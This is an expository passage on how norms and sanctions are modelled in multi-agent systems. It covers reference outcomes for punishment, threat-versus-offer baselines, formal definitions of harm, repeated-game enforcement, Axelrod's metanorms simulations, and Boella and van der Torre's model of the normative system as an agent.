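The status quo is another natural candidate, because people often judge a new rule by what they had before it. In *Conservative Social Laws*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2012) judge laws themselves in a similar way. They argue that a society will accept a law more readily if it requires little change, and look for laws that achieve the designer's aim with the least change from the existing situation. Their simplest measure counts the moves that a law forbids, but this count can mislead even when the starting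 point is settled. In their example, an administrator can lend a laptop to a director or to any of three teachers. Forbidding a loan to one of the teachers counts as a change of 1, although it affects no property that the designer can express in their formal language, which does not distinguish between the teachers.

For individual agents, the status quo fails the basic condition as a reference outcome. A robot that leaves its tools lying about and goes unpunished might earn 10 per meeting. If the designer then installs enough punishing agents to make the robot obey, it earns 2. Measured against the status quo, the robot suffers a punishment of 8, even though nobody is breaking the law any more. The status quo also changes, so a penalty that has been in force long enough becomes part of it and stops counting as a punishment.

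The remaining candidate is what the agent would have received had it complied. If the agent did comply, this is what it actually received, so its punishment is always 0 and this reference satisfies even the stricter condition. The table below gives one agent's punishment in the original game, measured from each candidate.

| Reference outcome | No norm exists, and both agents play 2 | The agent obeys and its partner deviates | The agent deviates and meets a punishing agent |
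|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient outcome | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Equilibrium without the norm | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Guaranteed minimum | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Status quo in which both return their tools | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Status quo in which neither does | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| What the agent would have received by complying | nothing to comply with | 0 | 7 |

The 7 in the last row depends on how far back we assume the deviating robot complied. If it had obeyed from the beginning, the punishing agent would have returned its tools too, and both would have got 2. If it had obeyed only in the present meeting, the punishing agent would still have played 2, and the robot would have got −10, so by this comparison it gains 5 by deviating. The first comparison is clearly the relevant one for deterrence, but it requires knowing what the punishing agent would have done without provocation, which is in its program and not in the payoff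 table. Boella and van der Torre's point about the controlled agents' behaviour therefore applies to the best reference outcome as well.

Building the condition into the measure also makes it miss undeserved punishment. Suppose a false report leads a punishing agent to play 2 against a robot that has always returned its tools. The robot gets −10 instead of 2, and most people would say it was punished undeservedly. Counted from compliance, however, its punishment is 0, because it did comply. A designer who uses this measure needs a different one to find out what the punishing agents do to innocent agents.

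### Nozick's baseline for threats and offers

Philosophers had a similar difficulty distinguishing threats from offers. Much of the modern discussion goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". On his account, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another when four conditions hold: the coercer wants to prevent an action, he credibly announces a consequence that would make the action less attractive than refraining, the other person refrains, and she does so partly to avoid that consequence. The punishing policy in the warehouse has this structure if the newcomer returns its tools because of it.

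A robber who will hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables and a salesman who will provide a holiday only if a customer pays both make a consequence depend on what the other person does. To tell a threat from an offer, one compares the proposed outcome that the recipient likes less with a baseline, which here is what normally happens. For the passer-by, that outcome is keeping her valuables and getting hurt, which is worse than what normally happens to people who keep their valuables, so the robber has made a threat. For the customer, it is not paying and getting no holiday, which is normal, so the salesman has made an offer.

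Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Kiener, in *Coercion*, calls these the statistical and the moral baseline, and quotes Nozick's example of a case in which they give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day, he proposes not to beat him the next day if and only if the slave now does something for him. This is an offer relative to what usually happens, since the slave would otherwise be beaten anyway, but a threat relative to what ought to happen. Nozick resolved the conflict by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat.

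His rule does not always favour the moral baseline. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of his cases, in which a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands that the addict also perform a disagreeable task. The addict presumably prefers the usual course of events, in which he only pays the money, so the new demand is a threat even if nobody ought to sell him drugs. The paper criticises this reasoning as a shift between frameworks. The criticism seems fair as far as the baseline goes, but the rule for choosing the baseline stays the same.

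The punishing agents' policy is equally ambiguous, because whether it is a threat or an offer depends on the warehouse's history. Under this policy, a newcomer that deviates gets −5. If robots in the warehouse have always returned their tools, −5 is worse than the usual 2, so the policy is a threat. If they have never returned their tools, everybody was already getting −5, so the same policy is an offer of cooperation in exchange for obedience.

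The difficulty remains if the recipient's preferences decide which baseline to use. Michael Gorr argued that if preferences matter when the two baselines differ, they should matter in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that workers would prefer to be paid for nothing, so by that standard an employer who proposes to fire people for not working is making a coercive threat. Likewise, the newcomer would most like to leave its own tools lying about while everyone else returns theirs, which gives it a utility of 10. Relative to that outcome, the newcomer loses 8 under the law even if it obeys and everyone treats it properly.

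Harry Frankfurt objected that Nozick's baseline is unstable. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they used to be, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead, which is roughly what remains after removing whatever the person making the proposal would contribute. This may work for a merchant, since his customers can go without the goods. It is harder to apply to the warehouse game, where every payoff comes from a meeting of two robots, so the table has no cell showing what the newcomer gets when the punishing agent is removed.

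Alan Wertheimer instead chose a moral baseline, on which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be. He adds that a threat coerces only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. This baseline handles the cases of the slave, the worker and the robber, and it resembles measuring punishment from what a compliant agent would have received. But Kiener reports that opponents accuse moralised accounts of circularity, and the charge is serious for a theory meant to explain norms. If an agent has an obligation because punishment follows a violation, and punishment is a loss relative to what the agent ought to have received, then we must know what ought to happen before we can say that there is an obligation.

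Brafman and Tennenholtz's designer can avoid the circularity because he announces the law first. He can state what counts as obeying it without mentioning punishment, and then calculate what an agent loses by disobeying. Punishment then explains why a utility maximiser would follow the law, but not what makes it a law. *O*ᵢ(*α*, *p*) could serve as a definition of obligation only if punishment explained the latter.

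### The default utility in definitions of harm

Somebody harmed both the exploited robot and the robot that suffers from a false report. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm formally, with autonomous systems in mind. They also measure a shortfall in utility, but they require that the agent's act caused it. The reference for that shortfall is a number, the default utility *d*, instead of an outcome.

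1. The utility of *o* is lower than *d*.
2. Performing this act instead of some alternative caused *o* instead of an outcome with a higher utility.
3. The alternative would not in fact have led to anything worse than *o*.

An act harms the person if it meets the first two conditions, and strictly harms the person if it also meets the third. An act can meet the second condition but not the third because the definition of causation allows one to hold some facts fixed while imagining the alternative.

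Their example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. Let his utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle. Let the default be 1, so Bob's actual utility is below the default. If one holds fixed that the car never hit the vehicle, steering into the fence caused him to be injured instead of unhurt, so the car harmed him. But if the car had done nothing, it would have hit the vehicle, so it did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes this third option and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The same kind of question arose with the deviating robot, whose loss depended on whether the alternative was obeying today or having obeyed all along.

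The default utility distinguishes harming someone from merely failing to benefit him. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so his default is the utility of not having them and he suffers no harm. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received new clubs every season, the default could plausibly be the utility of getting them, and the same decision would harm him. Similarly, on this account, a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States but not in a European country where waiters don't expect one. The causal structure is the same in all these cases, and the utilities can be too.

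Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it helps show exactly where people disagree. People who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life may agree about every fact and differ only about *d*. This position is reasonable for an account of how people argue about harm, but less helpful to someone programming a robot, who must choose a number.

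In the warehouse, a default of 2 gives sensible results. The conforming robot's partner harms it by playing action 2 instead of action 1, which leaves it with −10, below the default. The punishing agent harms a deviating robot, which gets −5 when it could have had 10, and also harms the innocent robot in the false-report case. The causal condition identifies who did the harm in each case, which Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition cannot do. With a default of −5, however, the punishing agent no longer harms the deviating robot, because the robot's −5 is not below the default. Measuring from the equilibrium without a law gives the same result.

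Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. They compare the outcome of an agent's action with what would have happened if the agent had taken the default action. Beckers and colleagues object that an agent who takes the default action can then never do harm. A doctor who follows clinical guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, she has not harmed the patient under this definition. Similarly, a punishing agent that acts on a false report does no harm if following its program is the default.

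Richens and colleagues, by contrast, object that the default utility gives false positives, because an act can cause an outcome below the default without being harmful by any ordinary standard. They also note that the two accounts are close. In their reading, the definition of strict harm amounts to their own, applied to every possible default action at once, with the default utility as a cut-off.

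Neither account derives the default from the utilities and the causal structure alone. The warehouse designer can supply one when he announces the law, by stating what a robot that returns its tools is entitled to find on the shelf. This entitlement is worth 2 in the original table, and every robot's owner can then tell whether the robot received less than the designer promised. Establishing whether the robot broke the law would still require other evidence, since an offender and the punishing agent that met it both receive −5.

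## Who carries out the punishment, and how violations are detected

Even when everybody agrees which robot left the drill in the wrong aisle, some other robot still has to punish it, and the designer of a new robot will have considered beforehand whether any would. Brafman and Tennenholtz address this by hardwiring the punishment. They describe the punishing agents as playing "irrationally" once they detect a violation, and note that punishing may lower the punisher's own payoff.

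In their prisoner's dilemma, though, the punishing robots need hardwiring mainly to make them obey the law themselves, and hardly at all to make them punish. Against a partner that leaves its tools about, a robot gets −10 by returning its own and −5 by leaving them, so strategy 2 is already its best reply. The punishing robot does worse than it did while everyone obeyed, but it would do worse still by not punishing, so a selfish robot would carry out the threat without special programming. A selfish robot would not return its tools when it meets law-abiding partners, however, because it could get 10 by leaving them about and only 2 by returning them.

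### When punishing costs the punisher

Many punishments are inconvenient for the agent that carries them out. In a variant of the warehouse example, the two robots act one after the other. The newcomer first decides whether to return its tool. If it doesn't, the other robot can either carry on with its work or block the newcomer's way out, and blocking wastes time for both. The payoffs in this example are invented.

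| What happens | Newcomer's payoff | Other robot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer returns the tool | 2 | 2 |
| Newcomer leaves it, other robot carries on | 10 | −10 |
| Newcomer leaves it, other robot blocks the exit | −5 | −12 |

By the time the other robot can act, the tool is missing, and blocking the exit would lower its payoff from −10 to −12, so a utility maximiser carries on without blocking it. The newcomer's designer can work this out in advance, so he expects a payoff of 10 and programs his robot to deviate. If he had believed the threat to block the exit, the other robot would have got 2 instead of −10.

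Nash equilibrium is too weak a test to rule out the bluff. Suppose the newcomer returns its tool and the other robot's program contains an instruction to block violators. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither robot gains by changing its plan alone. The newcomer would drop from 2 to −5, and the other robot would save nothing by deleting an instruction it never has to execute. Game theorists therefore often apply a stricter test, subgame perfection, which requires every player's plan to be its best choice at every point the game could reach, even those it never reaches. The instruction to block fails this test because blocking would not be the other robot's best choice if the newcomer kept the tool.

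Hardwiring fixes this if the newcomer's designer believes the instruction is permanent. Suppose he assigns probability *q* to that and otherwise expects no punishment. Deviating is then worth 10(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 10 − 15*q*, which is less than 2 only if *q* is above 8/15. The first designer can probably raise *q* above that level by publishing his code and letting an outsider lock it, but merely announcing a policy may not be enough. The first designer also has to be unable to change the code later, because he would want to after a violation.

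A threat can also be empty because the punisher depends on the offender. *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues) gives the example of an electricity broker that suffers when its energy provider fails to deliver. The natural response would be to switch providers, but no other provider in the region can supply enough, so the broker can only fall back on its contract, for instance by suing.

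### Punishing because it pays

Agents don't need hardwiring if they keep meeting the same partner and have enough to lose in later meetings. Suppose two utility maximisers play the warehouse prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each returns tools until the other robot fails to, then never returns them again. Each is using what Grose and Paternotte, in *Social Norms*, call the GRIM strategy.

Let *δ* be the weight that a robot puts on the next round compared with the present one, so that 10 in the next round is worth 10*δ* now. It can stand for impatience, or for the probability that the two robots will meet again. The two options are worth

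- obeying throughout: 2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*)
- deviating now: 10 − 5*δ* − 5*δ*² − … = 10 − 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* shows that obeying is at least as good when 2 ≥ 10(1 − *δ*) − 5*δ*, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 8/15.

The share of punishing agents in the population model had to exceed this same fraction, because a deviating robot receives a mixture of 10s and −5s in both cases. In the population, the −5s come from the share of its partners that punish. With a single partner, the 10 comes from the first meeting and the −5s from all later meetings, which together carry a share *δ* of the total weight.

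If *δ* is the probability of meeting again, 8/15 corresponds to an average of 15/7 meetings, or slightly more than two, so the relationship can be short. But the robots must not know which meeting will be the last. If they did, both would leave their tools about in that meeting regardless of what had happened earlier. There would then be no threat of punishment in the second-to-last meeting either, and cooperation would unravel back to the first.

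The threat passes the stricter test because, after a violation, each robot expects the other to play strategy 2 forever, and its best reply is to do the same. But one false alarm ends cooperation permanently. Both robots would then gain by agreeing to forget the alarm and cooperate again, which would raise each robot's payoff from −5 to 2. If they can negotiate, a robot that foresees this agreement has less to fear from deviating.

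Tit-for-tat is more forgiving, but it can give the victim a reason not to punish. Each robot copies what its partner did in the previous round, so an offender can restore cooperation by returning its tool once while the victim leaves its own. The offender gains 8 now and loses 12 in the next round (−10 instead of 2), so the threat deters it if 12*δ* ≥ 8, or *δ* ≥ 2/3. A victim that retaliates against a partner also playing tit-for-tat likewise gains 8 now and loses 12 in the next round, when the partner retaliates in turn, and the cycle repeats forever. When *δ* is above 2/3, the victim therefore does better by letting the first offence pass. The threat is both strong enough to deter the offender and worth carrying out only when *δ* is exactly 2/3.

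Grose and Paternotte see it as a strength that this way of modelling sanctions can express how long a punishment lasts and what provokes it. They see it as a weakness that the model does not distinguish punishment from any other behaviour that depends on what a partner did earlier. In the warehouse, two robots carrying out the grim threat look exactly like two robots that have no rule about tools.

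### What else the same threats can support

The calculation for the grim strategy is one case of the folk theorem, a general result so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. When players meet indefinitely and care enough about the future, a pattern of play can be an equilibrium if each player's average payoff is higher than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the warehouse, that lowest payoff is −5.

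Returning tools every time gives each robot an average of 2, well above the floor of −5. A rule that robots return their tools only on Sundays also keeps them above the floor. With one meeting a day, each robot then averages (2 − 30)/7, or −4. A robot that skipped a Sunday would lose cooperation on all future Sundays, which is enough to deter it if *δ* is at least about 0.914, and no robot gains by returning its tools alone on a Monday. A rule can also favor one robot. If robot A may leave its tools about in every third meeting while robot B always returns its own, A averages 4.67 and B averages −2. B will accept this if it is patient enough, because the alternative is −5.

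Repeated interaction can therefore explain how a rule holds without any authority behind it, but the same reasoning supports far too many rules to explain which one a group will follow. According to Grose and Paternotte, the game theorist Ken Binmore thinks social norms select among these equilibria by making one way of behaving stand out in a given context. This seems right as a description of how members of a group come to behave the same way, but it doesn't guarantee that they will settle on the daily rule rather than the Sunday one.

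### Who punishes those who do not punish

When there are more than two agents and punishing lowers the punisher's payoff, each agent would rather leave the punishing to somebody else. A robot that blocks exits loses 2 every time, while all the robots benefit if tools stop going missing. Ordinary free riders break the rule while others keep it. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) note in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that such free riding outcompetes cooperation unless something counteracts it. Second-order free riders keep the rule but never enforce it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that punishers provide a public good, which cooperators who do not punish can exploit.

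People nevertheless punish even those they will not meet again. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, regard this as an evolutionary puzzle, because in existing models altruistic cooperation among non-relatives was stable only in small groups.

Axelrod (1986), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, studied the problem by computer simulation. Each of his 20 agents had a level of boldness and a level of vengefulness. Whenever an agent could break the norm, the program drew a random probability *S* that each other agent would see it do so. The agent broke the norm if its boldness was greater than *S*, which raised its own payoff by 3 and lowered every other agent's by 1. An agent that saw the violation punished it with a probability equal to its own vengefulness. Punishing lowered the punisher's payoff by 2 and the offender's by 9. After every four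 rounds, agents with high payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their levels with occasional random mutations.

Each punishment lowered the punisher's own payoff, so vengeful agents tended to fall behind, and once vengefulness was low, bold agents did better. Axelrod concluded that the norm would collapse. He then added a metanorm, a norm about enforcing another norm. Agents could now punish those who had seen a violation and done nothing, which again lowered the punisher's payoff by 2 and the punished agent's by 9. He ran this version five times for 100 generations, and the norm became established every time.

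### Running the metanorms simulation for longer

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both versions of Axelrod's model and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without metanorms, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. With metanorms, the norm was in place in nearly all runs after 100 generations, which agrees with Axelrod's five runs. In the long run, however, it usually collapsed.

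The reason is that violations become rare. Suppose every agent is fully vengeful. An agent that breaks the norm gains 3 while the others lose 1 each, so it pulls ahead of them by 4. It expects to lose 171*S* through punishment by the 19 others, and each of them expects to lose 2*S* by punishing it, so punishment reduces its lead by 169*S*. Breaking the norm therefore gives it an advantage only if *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4 per cent.

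An agent that sees such a violation loses 2 if it punishes the violator. If it ignores the violation, each of the 18 remaining agents notices this with the same small probability *S* and then punishes it by 9, an expected loss of 162*S*. If *S* is 1 per cent, that loss is 1.62, so the agent does better by ignoring the violation. Agents then become less vengeful, which makes ignoring violations even safer, and eventually boldness returns. Vengefulness can also drift downwards by chance while nobody breaks the norm, since nothing then selects for it.

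Galan and Izquierdo also changed one assumption at a time.

| Change to the metanorms simulation | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01 | It collapsed much sooner, and the collapse was more lasting |
| Cost and size of punishment for not punishing divided by 10 | It collapsed quickly |
| Gain from breaking the norm raised from 3 to 10 | It held in almost all runs |
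| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | It collapsed quickly, and almost certainly for good |

The smaller penalties seem more realistic. With Axelrod's values, an agent could gain 3 in a round from breaking the norm but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish others. People may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting, but they seldom grumble at those who didn't complain.

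Oddly, a larger temptation preserves the norm. With a gain of 10, agents benefit from breaking it at values of *S* up to 11/169, or about 6.5 per cent, so violations are easier to see, as are agents that ignore them, and agents keep enforcing the norm. This depends on Axelrod's assumption that an agent is equally inclined to punish violators and to punish those who let violators off. If the two inclinations could vary separately, an agent could punish violators but not those who let them off, and the free riding would shift from the first kind of punishment to the second.

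How much the long-run collapse matters is debatable. A hundred generations already give each line of agents 400 chances to break the norm. Few human institutions keep the same payoffs for a million generations, although software agents might get through that many quickly. The collapse also depends on mutation. Without it, according to *Axelrod's metanorms models*, any population whose members all follow the same strategy would stay that way, so the starting conditions would continue to affect the outcome.

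In *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) argue that Galan and Izquierdo's findings also rest on particular assumptions. More practically, they object that Axelrod's agents know about all violations and punishments, and that copying a successful agent requires access to its private strategy. Neither assumption is reasonable in a file-sharing network or an electronic market. They propose agents that learn from their own experience, and they let an agent punish another for failing to punish a violation only if it saw that violation itself.

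### Punishment can stabilise almost anything

*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) gives a theoretical solution to the regress. If agents follow a rule, punish those who break it and also punish those who fail to punish, the arrangement can be stable in a large group, provided that the punishment is severe enough. The paper also shows the drawback, which is that this works for nearly any rule, because the argument doesn't depend on the rule being beneficial.

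Suppose 20 robots must repaint themselves every day, which lowers each robot's payoff by 3 and benefits nobody. Every robot sees everything the others do, and penalties are the same as in Axelrod's simulation. All 20 would be better off if they stopped together, but a robot that stops alone gains 3 and loses 171, because each of the other 19 imposes a penalty of 9. While every robot paints, there is nobody to punish, so a robot that paints but would not punish does no better than the others.

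Starting such a regime is harder than keeping it going. A single enforcer among 19 robots that don't paint would lose 38 a day by punishing them all. Acting together helps punishers. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which group members punish cheaters collectively. A robot that punishes only when enough others do never bears the loss of 38 alone.

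Brafman and Tennenholtz's designer avoids the regress by programming the controlled agents to punish, so they cannot choose to leave the job to others. The designer also chooses the rule, and so determines whether agents return tools or do pointless painting.

### Finding out who broke the rule

All these punishments require somebody to know about the violation. Suppose the newcomer cheats one of 100 possible partners, and only the victim remembers. The newcomer will face that victim in about one of every hundred later meetings, so its expected loss per later meeting is 0.07 instead of 7. It is deterred only if it expects to have about 115 meetings in the warehouse. If every robot hears of the offence and punishes it, slightly more than two meetings are enough, as before.

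Sharing information is therefore very valuable, but the robots have no obvious reason to do it honestly. A robot that files a report spends time for the benefit of others, and one that competes with the accused may prefer to file a false report. Nardin and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of reputation systems, in which agents use reports about past behaviour to decide whom to deal with. The remedies they list include rewarding agents that share information and giving less weight to reports from untrustworthy sources.

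The punishing agents in the warehouse cannot make up for poor detection by being harsher, since none of their strategies can push a sensible offender's payoff below −5. If each recognises an offender only half the time, and otherwise returns its tools as usual, a deviating newcomer averages 2.5 even when all 100 of its possible partners are punishing agents, compared with 2 if it complies. However many punishing agents there are, they can deter the newcomer only if they recognise offenders more than 8/15 of the time.

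Fines are easier to adjust. If breaking the rule gains an agent 8 and the authority detects violations with probability *q*, a utility-maximising agent complies only if the fine is greater than 8/*q*. If *q* is 1/4, the fine must exceed 32. Wrongful fines raise this minimum because they weaken the incentive to comply. If the authority also fines 5 per cent of agents that comply, compliance reduces the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 40.

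### Rare heavy penalties or frequent light ones

Only the product of the fine and the detection probability matters to a utility maximiser, so an authority can achieve the same deterrence with many combinations of the two. The economist Gary Becker concluded in his 1968 essay on crime and punishment that the cheapest way to deter is to check rarely and fine heavily, because catching offenders takes police and inspectors, while a large fine costs hardly more to collect than a small one. Checking one meeting in a hundred instead of one in four takes a twenty-fifth of the inspectors, and deters equally well if the fine rises from just over 32 to just over 800.

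The argument holds only if offenders are indifferent to risk. Becker noted that for people who like taking risks, a higher chance of conviction deters more than an equal proportional increase in the penalty. Rare heavy fines also spread the cost of accidents unevenly. A breakdown costs a robot's owner 8 on average under either policy, but with rare heavy fines, one owner in 100 pays 800 and the rest pay nothing.

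A fine deters only up to the amount an offender can lose. If a robot is worth 300 and its owner can walk away from it, a fine of 800 deters no more than a fine of 300, so the authority must check more than 8/300 of meetings, or about one in 37. Becker's reasoning still implies that the authority should take the whole robot for a single misplaced tool.

Cesare Beccaria had argued against such penalties two centuries earlier, in his 1764 treatise on crimes and punishments. He thought that a moderate but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that the offender hopes to escape. He also argued that severe penalties drive people to commit further crimes to escape punishment for the first. Suppose an inspector catches a robot that has left a tool in the aisle, for which it will forfeit everything. The robot can lose no more by ramming the inspector, and it might get away.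 Brafman and Tennenholtz's punishing agents create a similar problem, since they punish one forgotten tool as harshly as they can, forever.

To deter a robot that has committed a minor offence from committing a worse one, the authority has to reserve a harsher punishment for the worse offence. It could confiscate robots only for ramming inspectors and fine them 40 for leaving tools lying about. But with a fine of 40, it has to check more than one meeting in five, which takes over seven times as many inspections as confiscating robots for every offence.

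## The normative system as a player in the game

A second foundation for norms treats the normative system, which issues norms, judges violations and applies sanctions, as an agent in the game with its own beliefs and goals. The agent that has to follow the norm, called the subject below, predicts how this normative agent will react before choosing what to do. A robot's designer could instead describe an authority by two numbers, such as a checking rate of one meeting in five and a fine of 40. But somebody at the authority has to decide whether a tool in the wrong aisle breaks the rule, and then whether to collect the fine. Those decisions may depend on what that person saw and what else he wants.

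In *Strategic Interaction* (1969), the sociologist Erving Goffman described situations in which each party, before making a move, considers how the others will interpret it and respond. Some payoffs follow directly from the moves, as when a driver takes a bend too fast and ends up in a ditch. Others are decided by judges. A driver thinking of parking on a double yellow line has to consider whether a traffic warden will come past and whether she will accept an excuse.

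Boella and Lesmo included the judge in a formal model of norms in 2002. In their model, the normative system has to decide that the subject's behaviour counts as a violation and deserves a sanction. Applying the sanction is also one of the system's own actions, so a sanction does not follow automatically from a violation.

### Predicting the authority's reaction

In *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents*, Boella and van der Torre let the agents move one after another, once each. The subject moves first and the normative agent second. If a higher authority oversees the normative agent, it moves third, and so on up to an authority that nobody oversees. For each of its options, the subject predicts how the normative agent will respond, which may require predicting what the higher authority would do next. This method, recursive modelling, always ends because the highest authority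 has no further reaction to consider. The subject can work out that authority's choice first and then reason backwards to its own.

Recursive modelling replaces the search for an equilibrium. The reasoning is much the same as in the example of the blocked exit, except that the subject relies on its own model of the normative agent, including what that agent can observe. This model may be wrong: a subject that mistakenly believes nobody checks for missing tools will break the rule and face an unexpected sanction.

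The model uses rankings instead of numerical payoffs. Each agent has goals and desires, written as rules such as "if the subject breaks the norm, sanction it", and ranks sets of these rules. A selfish agent compares its options by which of its own goals each would leave unfulfilled, and considers unfulfilled desires only to break ties. A respectful agent gives priority to the normative system's goals.

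### Six conditions for an obligation

Boella and Lesmo's idea leaves two decisions to the normative system, one about whether an act was a violation and one about the sanction. Boella and van der Torre's definition separates them. A subject believes it has an obligation to do *x* in situation *q*, with sanction *s*, if it believes that all of the following hold:

1. In situation *q*, the normative agent has the desire and the goal that the subject does *x*.
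2. If the subject does not do *x* in that situation, the normative agent has the desire and the goal to count this as a violation.
3. The normative agent desires that there are no violations.
4. If the normative agent counts something as a violation, it has the desire and the goal to apply *s*.
5. The normative agent desires not to apply *s*.
6. The subject desires not to undergo *s*.

Conditions 3 and 5 concern only desires, so they don't contradict conditions 2 and 4. After a violation, the goals in conditions 2 and 4 take precedence, and the normative agent judges and sanctions even though it would rather not. When the subject has complied, those goals don't apply, and the desires keep the normative agent from sanctioning. A town that relied on speeding fines to balance its budget would fail condition 5, and perhaps condition 3 as well.

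Under the first account of obligation, *O*ᵢ(*α*, *p*), punishment was a loss of payoff relative to some reference outcome, which made it hard to distinguish from other losses. Under the six conditions, a sanction is a particular action that follows a judgement, so it doesn't depend on a reference outcome. If a robot returns its tools and gets −10 because its partner deviates, that loss isn't a sanction, since nobody judged the robot to be a violator or applied *s*. The same is true of the −5 that the punishing agent gets when it confronts a deviating robot.

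The definition also handles false reports better. The normative agent acts on its beliefs, so if it believes a false report that a robot kept its tool, it will sanction an innocent robot. In this model, that is a real sanction based on a false belief. When we measured punishment relative to what a compliant robot would have received, the innocent robot's punishment was 0.

All this depends on someone specifying which action is the sanction and what the normative agent wants, and goals are hard to observe. Boella and van der Torre concede that we cannot prove an agent has a certain goal, and that our only clue is whether it sanctions. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed explaining a system's behaviour as if it had beliefs and goals, whatever its internal workings. Suppose one file-sharing network slows the downloads of members who break a norm of sharing, while another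 offers fast downloads in exchange for shared files. An outsider who sees only the slow downloads cannot tell whether a member has broken a norm or declined an exchange. This is a weakness in a definition of obligation, though it does not affect a selfish member's choice, which is the same in both networks.

### A network that slows the downloads of members who do not share

In a peer-to-peer network, members download files from each other instead of from a central server. The network works only if enough members share their files, but sharing uses bandwidth, so each member would prefer to leave it to the others. Suppose a norm requires members to share, and the network's software can slow the downloads of those who don't. The reasoning below follows a worked example by Boella and van der Torre, which uses letters instead of concrete actions.

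The member has no relevant goals and only two desires. It wants to avoid sharing, but it wants even more to avoid slow downloads. The network satisfies the conditions above and can detect whether the member shares.

If the member doesn't share, the network can respond in four ways.

| Network's response | Goals left unfulfilled |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Member shares; count not sharing as a violation |
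| Record a violation only | Member shares; slow the downloads of violators |
| Slow the downloads only | Member shares; count not sharing as a violation |
| Record a violation and slow the downloads | Member shares |

The network chooses the last response because it leaves the fewest goals unfulfilled. This response goes against the network's desires to have no violations and to slow nobody's downloads, but desires count only when responses tie on goals.

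If the member shares, doing nothing leaves none of the network's goals or desires unfulfilled, so the network does nothing. The member therefore chooses between sharing and slow downloads. It dislikes slow downloads more, so it shares, and the network doesn't need to slow the member's downloads.

Condition 5 matters even though the sanction never occurs. Without this condition, the network would have no reason not to slow the downloads of a member that shares. A member that expected slow downloads whether or not it shared would stop sharing. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre point out in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that norms no longer motivate agents if the system sanctions without reason.

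The member may also expect to get away with a violation. Boella and van der Torre (2005), in *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics*, say that their model accounts for many ways an agent can violate a norm and expect no sanction. The network might not notice that the member has stopped sharing. It might notice but not count this as a violation, or count it as one but have a more important goal than slowing the member's downloads. Brafman and Tennenholtz's punishing agents, by contrast, respond to every violation they learn about.

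Some of these gaps are deliberate. *Policy Management* treats a permission as an exception to an obligation. The normative agent has a goal not to count an act as a violation in certain circumstances, and it ranks this goal above its goal to count the act as one. A warehouse could use this to let robots drop their tools in an emergency. Under the earlier rules, a robot that did so would have had to accept the penalty.

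The normative system can also aim to detect violations. *Modeling Control Mechanisms with Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2006) applied the approach to the Renewables Obligation, a British scheme that required electricity suppliers to obtain part of their supply from renewable sources and present certificates as proof. The paper translated the norms into conditional beliefs and goals of the normative system, some about detecting violations and others about sanctions. The model could then cover both the electricity that suppliers had to buy and the evidence they had to provide.

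### Authorities that answer to other authorities

Boella and van der Torre designed their model for communities in which members control their own computers and files. A central authority can expel a member, but it can't make that member's server provide a file. It therefore needs norms about how members apply their own local norms. In the model, the central authority obliges a local authority to count certain acts as violations, or not to count them as such. Failing to do so can itself be a violation. Announcing a local rule would not satisfy the central authority, because a rule that nobody enforces has no effect.

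In one example, a user wants to download a file from a provider. The provider forbids this, but the central authority obliges the provider to permit it. The provider would like to enforce its ban, but cares more about not being considered a violator by the central authority. The user predicts this and downloads the file, and the provider does nothing.

They then suppose that the user is a hacker whose access will damage the provider's system. They conclude that the provider will sanction the hacker and accept the consequences, because it cares more about avoiding damage than about its standing with the central authority. This does not quite follow from their formulas. The download causes the damage and has already happened by the time the provider reacts, so a sanction cannot prevent it. For the conclusion to hold, the provider would have to be able to refuse access beforehand or have some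 interest in deterring future hackers.

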